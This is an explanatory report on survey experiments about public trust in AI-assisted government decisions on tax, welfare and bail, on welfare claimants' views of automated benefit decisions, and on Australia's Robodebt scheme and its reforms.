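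The stakes differ a good deal between the descriptions. The tax description is mostly about typing errors and slow refunds, while a wrong welfare decision can leave someone without an income and a wrong bail decision can put someone in jail.

### AI as the government's agent

The researchers based the experiment on principal-agent theory, which economists and political scientists use to study delegation. In the theory, a principal gives a task to an agent who usually knows more about the work and may have different aims. The principal sees the results but not everything the agent does, so she can't be sure the agent is doing what she wants.

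In this case the government is the principal, the AI system is the agent, and citizens live with the results. Software has no aims of its own, but biased training data or a badly specified goal, for example, can still make its output differ from what the government wanted. The standard theory also assumes that the principal sets the terms, but governments often have to accept a supplier's standard product, and they may be unable to take the work back once their own experts have left. A more capable agent is therefore more useful but also harder to control.

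The researchers derive three problems from this. Suppose a system refuses the injured warehouse worker's sickness benefit.

- Assessability is whether anyone, including the agency, can understand how the system reached the refusal.
- Contestability is whether she can challenge the refusal and get it changed.
- Dependency is whether the agency could give the work back to officials if the system kept making mistakes.

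She would soon notice a problem with the first two, but might never hear about one with the third, because it concerns the agency's staffing and skills rather than her own case.

The theory fits software less well on remedies. A principal can dismiss an agent or withhold payment, but neither gives software a reason to do better. Sandri and Novelli, in *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy*, also count the providers of AI systems as agents, and a government can at least withhold payment from a company. *New development* (2026) distinguishes three relationships in which delegation can go wrong: between a user and an AI agent, between senior officials and junior ones who work with AI agents, and between the government and the firm that builds the system. The warehouse worker's refusal could result from a failure in any of them, and each would need a different remedy.

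### What respondents read

The researchers randomly assigned one of five versions of each description. In the human-run version of the tax description, officials check every return by hand, which is tedious, leads to mistakes and delays refunds. In the favourable AI version, a system finds missing entries and misplaced decimal points in seconds, refunds arrive sooner and costs fall.

The other three versions each repeat the favourable text and add a paragraph about one of the problems. In the dependency version, the tax office has laid off so many auditors that nobody can find the cause of errors in self-employed people's returns. In the assessability version, the manufacturer keeps the system's rules secret and the system gives no reasons.

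In the contestability version, an official must still sign every tax assessment, but the officials have far too many to read. They approve most of them unchecked, so in practice the AI decides. The AI also handles the first objection, and a taxpayer has to go to court to have a human look at her case.

After each description, respondents rated two statements about trust in government and two about losing control, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They also said whether the state should use more AI, less AI or about the same amount.

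### Trust rose while perceived control fell

The table compares each AI version with the human-run version across all three services, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets. The last column gives odds ratios, where a value below 1 means answers moved from "more AI" towards "less AI".

| Version | Trust in government | Perceived loss of control | Odds of an answer more favourable to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
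| Favourable AI | +0.51 (0.40 to 0.62) | +0.36 (0.24 to 0.48) | 0.36 (0.27 to 0.46) |
| AI with dependency | −0.51 (−0.63 to −0.40) | +1.29 (1.17 to 1.41) | 0.03 (0.02 to 0.04) |
| AI with low contestability | −0.45 (−0.56 to −0.34) | +1.22 (1.10 to 1.34) | 0.03 (0.02 to 0.05) |
| AI with low assessability | −0.55 (−0.66 to −0.44) | +1.29 (1.17 to 1.41) | 0.03 (0.02 to 0.04) |

The favourable description raised trust from 3.21 to about 3.7, still below the midpoint of 4, but it also made people feel less in control. Speed probably explains part of the gain in trust, because the human-run office was slow and one of the two trust statements was about whether the government makes "quick and good decisions". A human office with enough staff to pay refunds on time might have raised trust as much. Speed cannot explain the loss of control in the same way, since that happened even though the service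 had improved.

Support for more AI is harder to interpret. After reading the human-run version, 45.4 per cent of respondents wanted the state to use more AI, compared with 23 per cent after the favourable AI version. The researchers suggest that the favourable version largely satisfied the demand. Someone who has just imagined a tax office using AI well may think the current amount is right, so the lower figure is not a sign of rejection. Opposition was clearer after the risk versions, when between 65.6 and 70.5 per cent of respondents wanted less AI.

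These are large effects, but the risk paragraphs use strong language. One calls the tax office a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus", and another describes an authority "at the mercy" of its system. The contestability text for tax says an "anonymous machine" makes the important decisions, and respondents then rated whether "anonymous forces" make decisions that affect their lives. Since the text asked them to imagine that their own country worked this way, some may have agreed only because they had understood the text.

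The experiment also gives little reason to treat the three problems as separate causes. The researchers first tested the texts on another 301 people and asked what each text made them believe. Agreement that it is difficult to scrutinise how the government reaches decisions rose by 1.00 point with the assessability text, but also by 0.92 with the contestability text and 0.83 with the dependency text. Respondents seem to have formed a general impression of a badly run service whichever text they read. That impression could explain the similar effects in the table, which do not show that fixing one problem would restore trust while the others remained.

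None of the human-run versions had these flaws. An office where overworked officials sign refusals they haven't read, and only a court can correct them, would presumably lose trust even without AI. The effect of contestability may depend little on whether a human or an AI decides, since people in the British permit study also objected to systems with no right of appeal. Adding the same paragraph to the description of a human-run office would show how much of the lost trust is specific to AI.

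### Results for each service

Wuttke and colleagues say that their effects hold across all three services, and the separate results in their appendix largely support this. For each of the four AI versions, the effect on each of the three outcomes had the same direction in tax, welfare and bail. Three of the 36 estimates are not statistically significant, all of them for welfare. In that service, dependency lowered trust by 0.24 points (−0.49 to 0.01), low contestability lowered it by 0.20 (−0.44 to 0.05), and the favourable version raised perceived loss of control by 0.23 (−0.01 to 0.46).

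The levels in the next table suggest that the result for welfare has some explanation other than people minding the risks of AI less there. "AI with a risk" is the average of the three risk versions. The percentages are approximations calculated from the published regression estimates.

| Outcome | Version | Tax | Welfare | Bail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government (1 to 7) | Human-run | 3.31 | 2.97 | 3.26 |
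| | Favourable AI | 3.72 | 3.64 | 3.64 |
| | AI with a risk | 2.72 | 2.69 | 2.76 |
| Perceived loss of control (1 to 7) | Human-run | 3.98 | 4.24 | 4.21 |
| | Favourable AI | 4.33 | 4.47 | 4.64 |
| | AI with a risk | 5.46 | 5.47 | 5.33 |
| Want more AI | Human-run | 45% | 55% | 32% |
| Want less AI | Human-run | 15% | 12% | 25% |
| | AI with a risk | 68% | 70% | 67% |

Respondents who read the risk versions had almost the same trust in all three services. The human-run welfare text describes waits of four to six weeks that can cause hardship for people in urgent need of money, so trust in welfare started lower and fell less. The low starting point also explains why the favourable AI version raised trust most for welfare, by 0.67 points compared with 0.41 for tax and 0.38 for bail.

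The small differences between services in the AI versions are surprising if stakes matter a great deal. A system that nobody can question damaged trust in government about as much when it checked tax returns as when it helped to decide who goes to jail. This may be partly because the statements respondents rated were about the government and the country as a whole. A respondent could be appalled by AI in bail decisions and still rate her trust in government much the same. Respondents also rated three descriptions in a row, so suspicion of a secretive tax system may have carried over to the next description and made the services look more alike. Analysing only the first description each person read would avoid this, but would leave only about 80 people for each version of each service.

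### A lower level or a stronger reaction

In this experiment, the claim that people accept less autonomy as the stakes rise can mean either that fewer people accept AI in higher-stakes services or that learning of a flaw reduces acceptance more in those services. In an invented example, 60 per cent of people accept AI in tax and 40 per cent in bail, and both figures fall by 20 points when people learn that nobody can challenge the system's decisions. Acceptance is lower in bail, but the reaction to the flaw is the same. If both services instead started at 60 per cent and acceptance fell to 50 per cent for tax and 20 per cent for bail, the reaction would be stronger in bail.

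Lower acceptance of AI in bail decisions is a reason to be slower to introduce it there. Spending more on safeguards for bail would be justified if people reacted more strongly there, because the same safeguard would then prevent a larger loss of acceptance.

The experiment can detect a stronger reaction in one service than in another, because random assignment within each service gives separate effects for tax and bail. The researchers' main analysis does not compare these effects, because it allows the starting level to differ between services but assumes that each AI version has the same effect in every service. The effects can be compared using the separate results in the appendix, although the researchers had made no predictions about this comparison.

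In those results, the reaction was probably weaker for bail than for tax. On average, the risk versions raised perceived loss of control by 1.12 points for bail and 1.48 for tax. The margin of error on this 0.36-point gap is just under 0.3, by a rough calculation from the published intervals. The share of people who wanted less AI also rose less for bail, by about 42 percentage points compared with 53 for tax. More people in the bail group had wanted less AI before reading about any, and after the risk versions the share was about the same across the services.

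The evidence on the favourable version is much less precise. That version raised perceived loss of control by 0.43 points for bail and 0.35 for tax, with a margin of error of about 0.34 on the difference. The true effect could be twice as large for bail as for tax, or it could be smaller for bail.

The experiment is less suited to measuring the level of acceptance, because it never asked whether AI is appropriate for bail decisions. The closest question was whether the state should use more AI, which respondents answered after reading about one service. Among those who read the human-run version, 32 per cent wanted more AI if the service was bail, 45 per cent if it was tax and 55 per cent if it was welfare. The gap between bail and tax is too large to be due to chance and fits the claim that higher stakes lower acceptance. The welfare figure does not fit, because losing a benefit usually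 does more harm than waiting for a refund. Respondents may have been judging which service most needs to be faster, and the welfare text gave them the most reason to want more AI.

The descriptions also differ in how much the AI does. For tax, it does the first check of the forms. For welfare, it processes the whole application, and simple cases are often approved within 24 hours. For bail, it only produces a risk score at the start, rather than deciding who stays in jail. The service with the highest stakes has one of the least autonomous systems, so if people dislike both high stakes and high autonomy, the two effects could cancel out.

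Even the same problem is described differently across the texts. Dependency means mass lay-offs in the tax and welfare offices, while in the courts, judges defer to the risk score and gradually lose the skill to question it. Lay-offs may anger people more. A fairer test would describe each flaw in the same words for all three services and give the AI the same role in each, first advising an official and then deciding alone.

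### The "failure by success" argument

Wuttke and colleagues use their results to warn of a "failure by success", in which the early success of automation causes a later loss of trust. In their scenario, an agency automates routine work, the service gets faster and people trust the government more. The agency then extends the system to more decisions and cuts staff. As people encounter AI more often, they learn that they can't understand or challenge its decisions, and by then the agency lacks the officials to do the work without it.

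In the experiment, the favourable version raised trust by half a point, and the risk versions lowered it to half a point below its starting level. But these are answers to different texts in a single survey, and they don't show how opinions develop over years of using a service. The researchers acknowledge that they could not survey people in the future and that their texts only approximate what those people might know.

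The step from one end to the other is an assumption. Agencies might respond to early complaints by giving reasons and keeping enough officials to hear appeals, so the risk texts would never become accurate. People might also get used to automated decisions, as taxpayers did to pre-filled returns, or never learn about the risks, since an agency's loss of expertise is nearly invisible until something goes wrong. The effect of reading a vivid paragraph may also fade within days.

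Like the BCG survey, the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* reports that people who know more about AI tend to be more optimistic about the government's use of it. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because knowing how a chatbot works is different from knowing that a benefits office can no longer check its own decisions.

*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares survey answers from before and after the spread of generative AI, which produces text and images. Average acceptance fell in five of seven scenarios. Across all seven, the share of "not acceptable at all" answers rose from 23.9 to 30.1 per cent.

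This shows that acceptance can fall as AI becomes more common, which is part of the "failure by success" argument. But successful public services may not have caused the fall, since people had also been reading about chatbots, fake images and job losses. To test the argument directly, researchers would have to question the same claimants before their benefits office adopted a system and for several years afterwards, and compare them with claimants at an office that didn't adopt one.

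In both surveys, acceptance was also lower for high-impact decisions, and lowest for prisoner release, ending a patient's therapy and hiring. But strong opposition also grew markedly for uses that people had found much more acceptable, such as detecting fake news and setting insurance premiums.

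## Welfare benefits: what claimants and non-claimants accept

A national survey about automated benefit decisions mostly records the views of people who do not claim benefits. Claimants have more to lose from the same decision, so comparing their answers with other people's is another way to test whether higher stakes lower acceptance. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) reports three experiments that made this comparison among 3,249 members of Prolific's online panel.

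The first experiment, in February 2022, had 987 respondents in the United States, who resembled the population in age, sex and ethnicity. About a fifth claimed welfare benefits. The second, in September 2022, had 1,462 respondents in the United Kingdom and concerned Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit for people of working age. Almost half claimed it. The third, in December 2024, had 800 American respondents, half of them claimants. In each experiment, about half of the respondents gave their own views. The rest answered as they thought the other group would, with claimants answering for non-claimants and non-claimants for claimants.

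In the first two experiments, respondents compared a public servant with an AI program that usually decided sooner but wrongly rejected more applicants. American respondents read that public servants took eight weeks to decide. They rated 36 combinations, in which the program was one to six weeks faster and made 5 to 30 per cent more wrongful rejections. British respondents read that public servants took four weeks, and they rated 20 combinations of zero to three weeks saved and zero to 20 per cent more wrongful rejections. Both groups answered on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program).

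### What one week is worth

Faster decisions made people more willing to use the program, and more errors made them less willing. Based on the ratio of these effects, saving one week offset an increase in wrongful rejections of 2.4 percentage points in the United States and 5 points in the United Kingdom.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a benefit they are entitled to, and officials wrongly reject 100 of them. American officials pay the other 900 after eight weeks, and British officials pay them after four. At the American exchange rate between speed and wrongful rejections, paying a week sooner would make up for 24 extra wrongful rejections, so a program could pay after seven weeks and wrongly reject 124 people. At the British rate, a week would make up for 50, so a program could pay after three weeks and wrongly reject 150.

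An applicant doesn't know whether she will be among those rejected. At the American rate, she accepts an extra 2.4 percentage points of risk of wrongful rejection to get an answer one week sooner. That makes sense if a wrongful rejection is about as bad as waiting 42 more weeks, or 20 weeks at the British rate. Some claimants lose more time than that. In *Stigma in the system*, research by the British charity Turn2us, a wheelchair user describes two rejections and a tribunal in a process that took 18 months. If every wrongful rejection meant an 18-month wait, saving one week would justify an increase of only 1.3 percentage points in wrongful rejections.

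In this example, "5% more false rejections" means 5 percentage points more, as Dong and colleagues interpret it. But the article gives no error rate for the officials in these two experiments, and respondents could have read the phrase as a 5 per cent increase in the officials' number of false rejections. On that reading, one week would be worth only two or three extra wrongful rejections in the American case and five in the British one.

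One week is an eighth of the American wait but a quarter of the British one, so the two rates also do not show that British people mind errors less. For each 1 per cent off the wait, the rates are almost identical, at 0.19 and 0.20 points, and the third experiment also produced a rate of about 0.2. People may judge a saving by its share of the total wait, although a claimant's rent is due at the same time however long the wait is.

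Attitudes may also have changed since 2022. According to NatCen, the share of people in Britain concerned about AI that assesses eligibility for welfare rose from 44 per cent in 2022/23 to 59 per cent in 2024/25. The third experiment suggests that Americans still traded speed for accuracy at a similar rate in December 2024. But its respondents chose between AI programs, so it could not show whether people had become less willing to use AI programs at all.

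### When the program is as good as the official

In one of the 20 British combinations, the program was exactly as fast and accurate as a public servant. The average answer was 45.4, slightly on the public servant's side of the midpoint. Better outcomes cannot explain this preference unless respondents doubted the stated speed and accuracy, so part of it may be a wish for respect. The preference was weak, and by a rough calculation from the published coefficients, making the program half a week faster would cancel it out. Answers also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 28.7 points, so many respondents preferred the program.

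The exchange rate alone does not show whether people would prefer a program to an official. British respondents find a program that is one week faster and 5 points less accurate about as attractive as one that equals the official, so they would still lean slightly towards the official. The American experiment did not include a program equal to the official, so it is unclear which of the two Americans would prefer if both performed equally.

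### The claimant gap

Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide in all 36 American and all 20 British combinations. The average gap was 5.9 points in the United States and 5.7 in the United Kingdom, roughly the effect of 3 or 4 more wrongful rejections per 100 applicants. But the groups overlap a great deal. In a random pair of one claimant and one non-claimant, the claimant would be the less willing only about 55% of the time.

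In the United States, the gap between claimants and non-claimants reached 13 points when the program was only slightly faster and slightly less accurate. This could mean that claimants object to something besides errors. But when the program made many more errors, both groups rated it poorly, which left less room for a gap.

The groups also answered different questions. *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2024), an earlier version of the article, gives the American wording. Claimants who gave their own views read "You are applying for a social benefit", while non-claimants read that someone else in their city was applying. People might be more cautious about their own application than about someone else's, whether or not they claim benefits.

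The answers from people who took the other group's perspective help distinguish between these explanations. The table shows how much more willing each group was to let AI decide than claimants who gave their own views. The differences are calculated from the published averages.

| Who answered | Whose application | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants, as non-claimants | Someone else's | +1.1 | +4.8 |
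| Non-claimants, own views | Someone else's | +5.9 | +5.7 |
| Non-claimants, as claimants | Their own | +6.4 | +4.2 |

When both groups imagined applying for benefits themselves, non-claimants were still more willing to accept AI, by 6.4 points in the United States and 4.2 points in the United Kingdom. Most of the gap therefore comes from differences between the groups rather than the wording of the question. Higher stakes may be one such difference, but claimants also have lower incomes on average and more experience of benefits offices, and either could make them more wary of AI.

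### Misjudging the other group

The last row of the table also shows how far non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness. In the United States, non-claimants' answers barely changed when they imagined themselves as applicants. In the United Kingdom, the researchers paid respondents £0.03 for each answer within 5 points of the other group's average, and non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points. Respondents could earn at most £0.60 this way, on top of a £1.60 fee. A larger reward might have made them think harder, but it could not have given them information about what claimants believe.

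The study found no credible evidence that non-claimants judged better if they had claimed benefits before, knew a claimant or expected to claim soon. A former claimant on an advisory board may therefore be a poor substitute for current claimants, although the study might have missed a modest improvement.

Dong and colleagues conclude that claimants understand non-claimants better than non-claimants understand them. The British results support this, since claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by only 0.9 points, which could be due to chance. The American results are less clear, because claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points, with a margin of error of more than 4, so their error may have been as large as the non-claimants' 6.4. The researchers also did not preregister the American analyses, which the earlier version of the article calls exploratory.

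### Claimants gave speed less weight

In the third experiment, each person chose one AI program from each of 30 pairs. Respondents read that public servants took 40 working days and wrongly rejected 30 per cent of applicants, so "10% more" wrongful rejections meant 33 per cent. The table gives some of the average marginal component effects (AMCEs), in percentage points, that Dong and colleagues report for respondents who gave their own views.

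| Change in the program | Claimants | Non-claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Wait 10% shorter | +1 | +6 |
| Wait 30% shorter | +7 | +12 |
| Wait 50% shorter | +11 | +19 |
| 10% more wrongful rejections | −12 | −11 |
| 30% more wrongful rejections | −35 | −39 |
| 50% more wrongful rejections | −58 | −64 |

Claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, and gave accuracy about 9 per cent less weight. Suppose an agency halves the wait from 40 to 20 working days, but wrongful rejections rise from 30 to 33 per cent. If the two effects are additive, non-claimants would choose the changed program over the original about 58 per cent of the time, and claimants about 49 per cent. Surveying only non-claimants would therefore overestimate claimants' support for the change.

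This result is hard to reconcile with the simplest explanation of the claimant gap, that claimants were more averse to AI because a wrongful rejection harms them more. If that were the reason, they should have given accuracy more weight than non-claimants did. Careless answers cannot explain the pattern either, because they would have reduced the effects of speed and accuracy in the same proportion. Perhaps claimants doubted that decisions would be as fast as promised, or cared about something the experiment left out.

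The third experiment provides only weak support for the idea that claimants understand non-claimants better than non-claimants understand them. Non-claimants overestimated the importance of speed to claimants by 8.2 percentage points and of accuracy by 4.9. Claimants judged the importance of speed to non-claimants fairly well but underestimated the importance of accuracy by 8.0 points.

### What else claimants want

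Surveys of Universal Credit claimants suggest that the experiments may have left out qualities of the service that matter to claimants. In *Bureaucratic Justice in Universal Credit*, Tomlinson, Cichocka and colleagues (2024) studied which qualities predict whether claimants consider the service fair and legitimate. In May 2024, YouGov surveyed 1,514 people who were claiming Universal Credit or had claimed it within the past year. Individualised treatment, such as officials listening to claimants and understanding their situation, was the strongest predictor (coefficient 0.37). Efficiency, which included how easily claimants could reach an official and how promptly decisions came, was second (0.23).

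These are correlations, and the effect of individualised treatment may look larger than it is because the survey measured it with more questions than the other qualities. But the correlations are consistent with the weaker appeal of speed. If a claimant's main complaint is that nobody understood her situation, a program that decides in three weeks instead of four does not address it.

Tomlinson, Halliday and colleagues (2025), in *Trade-offs in Bureaucratic Justice in Universal Credit*, report a March 2025 YouGov survey of 2,093 current or former claimants. Respondents imagined reporting a change in their circumstances and chose between a response within 24 hours with a "moderate" chance of an error in their payment and a response after a month with a "very low" chance. They preferred the slower response by 56 per cent to 44. Among people whose day-to-day activities were limited a lot by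 a disability or health problem, 62 per cent chose it, compared with 52 per cent of those without such limits.

The 44 per cent who chose speed show that many claimants will risk an error for a much faster answer. The time saved was a larger share of the total wait than in any option Dong and colleagues offered, and the error affected a payment rather than the whole claim. The question did not mention AI, so people who distrust software could choose the fast process without agreeing to an automated decision.

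The same survey described Sarah, a claimant who missed an appointment and faced a sanction. Sixty-eight per cent of respondents preferred an official who used discretion and spared her, even though other claimants in similar circumstances had been sanctioned. The other 32 per cent preferred consistency. The majority's preference is the opposite of the suspicion of discretion that may explain the British results on parking permits. Parking spaces are scarce, whereas sparing Sarah takes nothing from other claimants. But the discretionary option was also the lenient one. A version in which discretion led to a harsher sanction would show whether claimants value the official's judgement or only the result.

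Some claimants do not find officials reassuring. In *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten applicants for food benefits in the United States who had each been rejected at least once (interview dates not given). Hostile caseworkers had made some of them feel like criminals. Some expected to ask an AI assistant questions more freely because they would avoid the social interaction. However, the assistant only explained the rules and made no decisions. Nine of the ten participants also had a degree, and the researchers had recruited them on Reddit, so they were probably more comfortable with technology than most applicants.

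### Why a right of appeal changed so little

In the British experiment, Dong and colleagues told a randomly chosen group that dissatisfied claimants could appeal to a public servant. These respondents were more likely to believe that an appeal was possible, but their preference between AI and the public servant did not change significantly. The Max Planck Society's press statement *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) says the information slightly increased trust, but the article reports no such effect.

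The result does not rule out a modest effect from the right of appeal. If the published coefficient uses the same scale as the one for the claimant gap, the estimated increase in willingness is about 2 points, and the true increase could be as large as 4.

Appeals mattered more in other studies. In the British permit experiment, removing the right of appeal lowered acceptance of a system by 9 to 12 points. In the American hiring experiment, offering human review after a rejection raised acceptance by 16 points. NatCen reports that 65 per cent of British adults would be more comfortable with AI if they could appeal to a human.

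These results are compatible because the studies asked for different comparisons. In the permit and hiring experiments, one system could allow an appeal when the other did not. Dong and colleagues asked people to choose between AI and a public servant, whose decisions claimants can normally appeal too, so an appeal gave them little reason to prefer the AI. Respondents may also have paid less attention to the information about appeals because it stayed the same in all 20 rounds, while speed and accuracy changed.

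People can find an automated system more acceptable if it allows appeals than if it doesn't, and still prefer a human official to either. Researchers could test this explanation by varying the right of appeal from round to round, separately for the AI and the public servant.

Claimants may also expect little from an appeal. The charity Z2K told Big Issue, a British magazine, that review teams sometimes suspend Universal Credit claims for months. Claimants cannot formally challenge a suspension, because it is not a decision to close the claim. Someone who has been through this could doubt that an appeal would help in time, even if she believes that a right of appeal exists.

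### Whom to ask about welfare systems

The stakes of a benefit decision are higher for people who claim benefits. Most people in a representative sample do not, so an automated rejection would affect someone else. About a fifth of the first American sample claimed benefits, so the overall average was only 1.2 points below the non-claimants' average but 4.7 points above the claimants'. A larger representative sample would estimate the overall average more precisely but would not bring it closer to claimants' views.

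In Britain, 8.34 million people claimed Universal Credit in December 2025, according to Nation.Cymru's *DWP extends deadline for benefits switch in effort to help vulnerable claimants*. Roughly one adult in seven is therefore a claimant, and a sample of 1,000 adults would include about 140 of them. An agency that wants to know claimants' views has to recruit more of them and publish their answers separately. Similarly, the 2024 British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute recruited extra people on low incomes, who saw less benefit in every use of AI than people on higher incomes did, according to Say.

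Non-claimants have a legitimate say, since they pay for the system and may need it one day. They are well placed to judge how much public money faster decisions are worth. But their answers are poor evidence of how many wrongful rejections claimants would accept for faster decisions, because non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness even when the researchers paid them to predict it.

Claimants can also help choose the questions, which a fixed-option survey does not allow. The Resolution Foundation's *Listen and learn* (2026) reviewed Universal Credit with claimants, and Amsterdam consulted welfare clients about a fraud-detection system. The choice of question matters in Britain because the government's latest trial does not let AI decide claims. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs Universal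 Credit, is testing a model that picks claims for review. The department says its staff will make every decision.

Being picked for review can itself be a burden. The Administrative Fairness Lab, the research group behind the two YouGov surveys, says that only 21 per cent of reviews find a payment error, so 79 of every 100 claimants reviewed would go through the process without any error in their payments. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, expect millions of claimants to face such a review in the coming years. The burden may also fall unevenly. The department has admitted that an older model, which checks requests for advance payments, flags too many overseas claimants (Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). A consultation that asked only about speed and wrongful rejections would miss these burdens,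 because a claimant can go through months of checks and still receive the right decision.

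## Automated welfare decisions in Australia and the Netherlands

Two of the best-known failures in automated welfare also began as efforts to find people who might be overpaid. Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded money that many claimants did not owe, and the Dutch tax authority treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters over childcare benefits. Amsterdam later designed Smart Check with such failures in mind. Officials were involved in all three systems, but at different stages.

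| System | What the software did | What officials did | What a false alarm meant for the claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, online phase | Calculated debts and sent notices | Dealt with people who objected | A demand for money she did not owe |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Scored applications for risk | Examined high-risk applications and decided | Scrutiny, and repayment of the whole benefit if an official found even a small mistake |
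| Smart Check | Flagged applications for investigation | Investigated and decided | An investigation, and perhaps a late payment |

### How averaging created false debts

Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Taskforce establishment and inquiry outcomes*. It used fixed rules rather than AI. People on income support reported their earnings every fortnight, and the law based each fortnight's benefit on that fortnight's earnings. But the tax office gave the Department of Human Services only their total earnings for the year.

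According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the software spread the annual total evenly over the year's fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department asked them to show that they had reported correctly. If they couldn't, it demanded the supposed overpayment back.

Suppose a woman looks for work from July to December, earns nothing and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. In January she stops claiming it and starts a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight. By the end of the Australian tax year in June, she has earned A$26,000. Under a simplified rule, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight.

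| July to December | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$100 |
| Overpayment per fortnight | A$0 | A$400 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,200 |

She reported everything correctly and owes nothing. Someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it while claiming would have the same annual total but would owe A$5,200. Only the dates of the earnings distinguish the two cases. According to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, whose author wrote an expert report on the scheme, averaging suits people with stable earnings but fails for many others, especially students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

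The department had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. In its own 2014 analysis, just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amount an officer calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The Australian Greens' *Robodebt*, a political party's account, says that averaged debts in a 2014 pilot were on average 13 per cent higher than manual ones. Individual errors can be much larger than that average, because debts that are too low offset some of those that are too high.

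### What officials stopped doing

The Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* describes how, before the online system, an officer who found a discrepancy would ask the employer when the person had earned the money. In the example, a start date from the employer would have been enough to close the case, without the officer needing any special judgement or sympathy.

The online system passed this work to claimants, who had to find payslips and bank statements for jobs that might go back to 2010. The department had previously carried out about 20,000 manual reviews a year, according to the extracts in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). According to the Greens' account, the scheme sent out 20,000 debt notices a week at its peak in 2017. If each notice took two hours to check, the department would have needed more than 1,000 full-time officers to check them all. The planned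 savings therefore depended on not checking whether each debt existed.

The Royal Commission into Robodebt, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found "no meaningful human intervention" in how the scheme's online phase calculated debts and notified people of them (quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, 2023). It also considered the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm (IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*).

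In principle, the scheme offered human review to claimants who objected. But some letters gave no telephone number and did not explain how the department had calculated the debt, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The woman in the example might not have realised that the calculation assumed she was working in August. If she did get through, she might have reached one of the many short-term staff hired to handle inquiries who lacked the expertise to help.

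The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, rejected averaging in numerous cases, yet the scheme continued, as Community Legal Centres Australia point out. A successful appeal cancelled one person's debt but did not stop the software from applying the same rule to thousands of others. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the department identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal issues and bring them to senior officials' attention, and that the tribunal's successor publish important first-instance decisions on social security.

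### The unlawful rule and the drive for savings

Removing officials from the process does not explain the whole failure. The scheme's first version was manual, according to the trade publication BTW Media. An officer who averaged the woman's income by hand would also have arrived at A$5,200.

Averaging was lawful in limited circumstances. Before Robodebt, officers used it rarely, usually with the claimant's agreement and other evidence that her income had been regular. In 2014 a lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned that using averaging as the sole basis for a debt might not be consistent with the law, and in January 2015 a colleague advised strongly against the proposal. According to the Attorney-General's Department, officials at Human Services then removed the references to averaging from a briefing for the minister. The proposal that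 a cabinet committee approved in March 2015 stated that the way of assessing income would not change.

The Royal Commission described a department under intense pressure to find savings, and a minister who presented himself as a "welfare cop". This pressure also weakened the institutions that could have stopped the scheme. After public criticism, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in 2017 and found it lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later concluded that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had misled colleagues preparing the cabinet proposal. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

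According to the Australian Greens, the government claimed A$1.7 billion from 453,000 people through Robodebt, or about A$3,750 each. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said that aspects of income averaging did not comply with the law. The government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone, cancelled the existing ones and promised to repay the money it had collected on them. In 2020 it settled a class action, and the prime minister apologised (APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024)).

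The government could refund the money, but other losses were harder to reverse. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. A survey respondent who thinks of a wrong debt as a refundable sum would underestimate the stakes.

### Australian reforms by 2026

The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear path to review, explanations in plain language and published rules that outside experts can examine. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit the systems. The Australian Government accepted 56 of the commission's recommendations, some only in principle.

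Legislation has been slow to follow. The Australian government finished consulting the public on a framework in January 2025 and listed automated decisions among its AI safety priorities in July 2026. By November 2026 it had not announced when it would publish a draft, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news report on a warning from the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research organisation. In September, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill, which would require agencies to explain automated decisions and generally prevent them from automating discretionary judgements (OPAX, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, 2026). The House of Representatives was still considering the bill in November.

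The Australian Information Commissioner checked 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four publicly disclosed doing so, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*.

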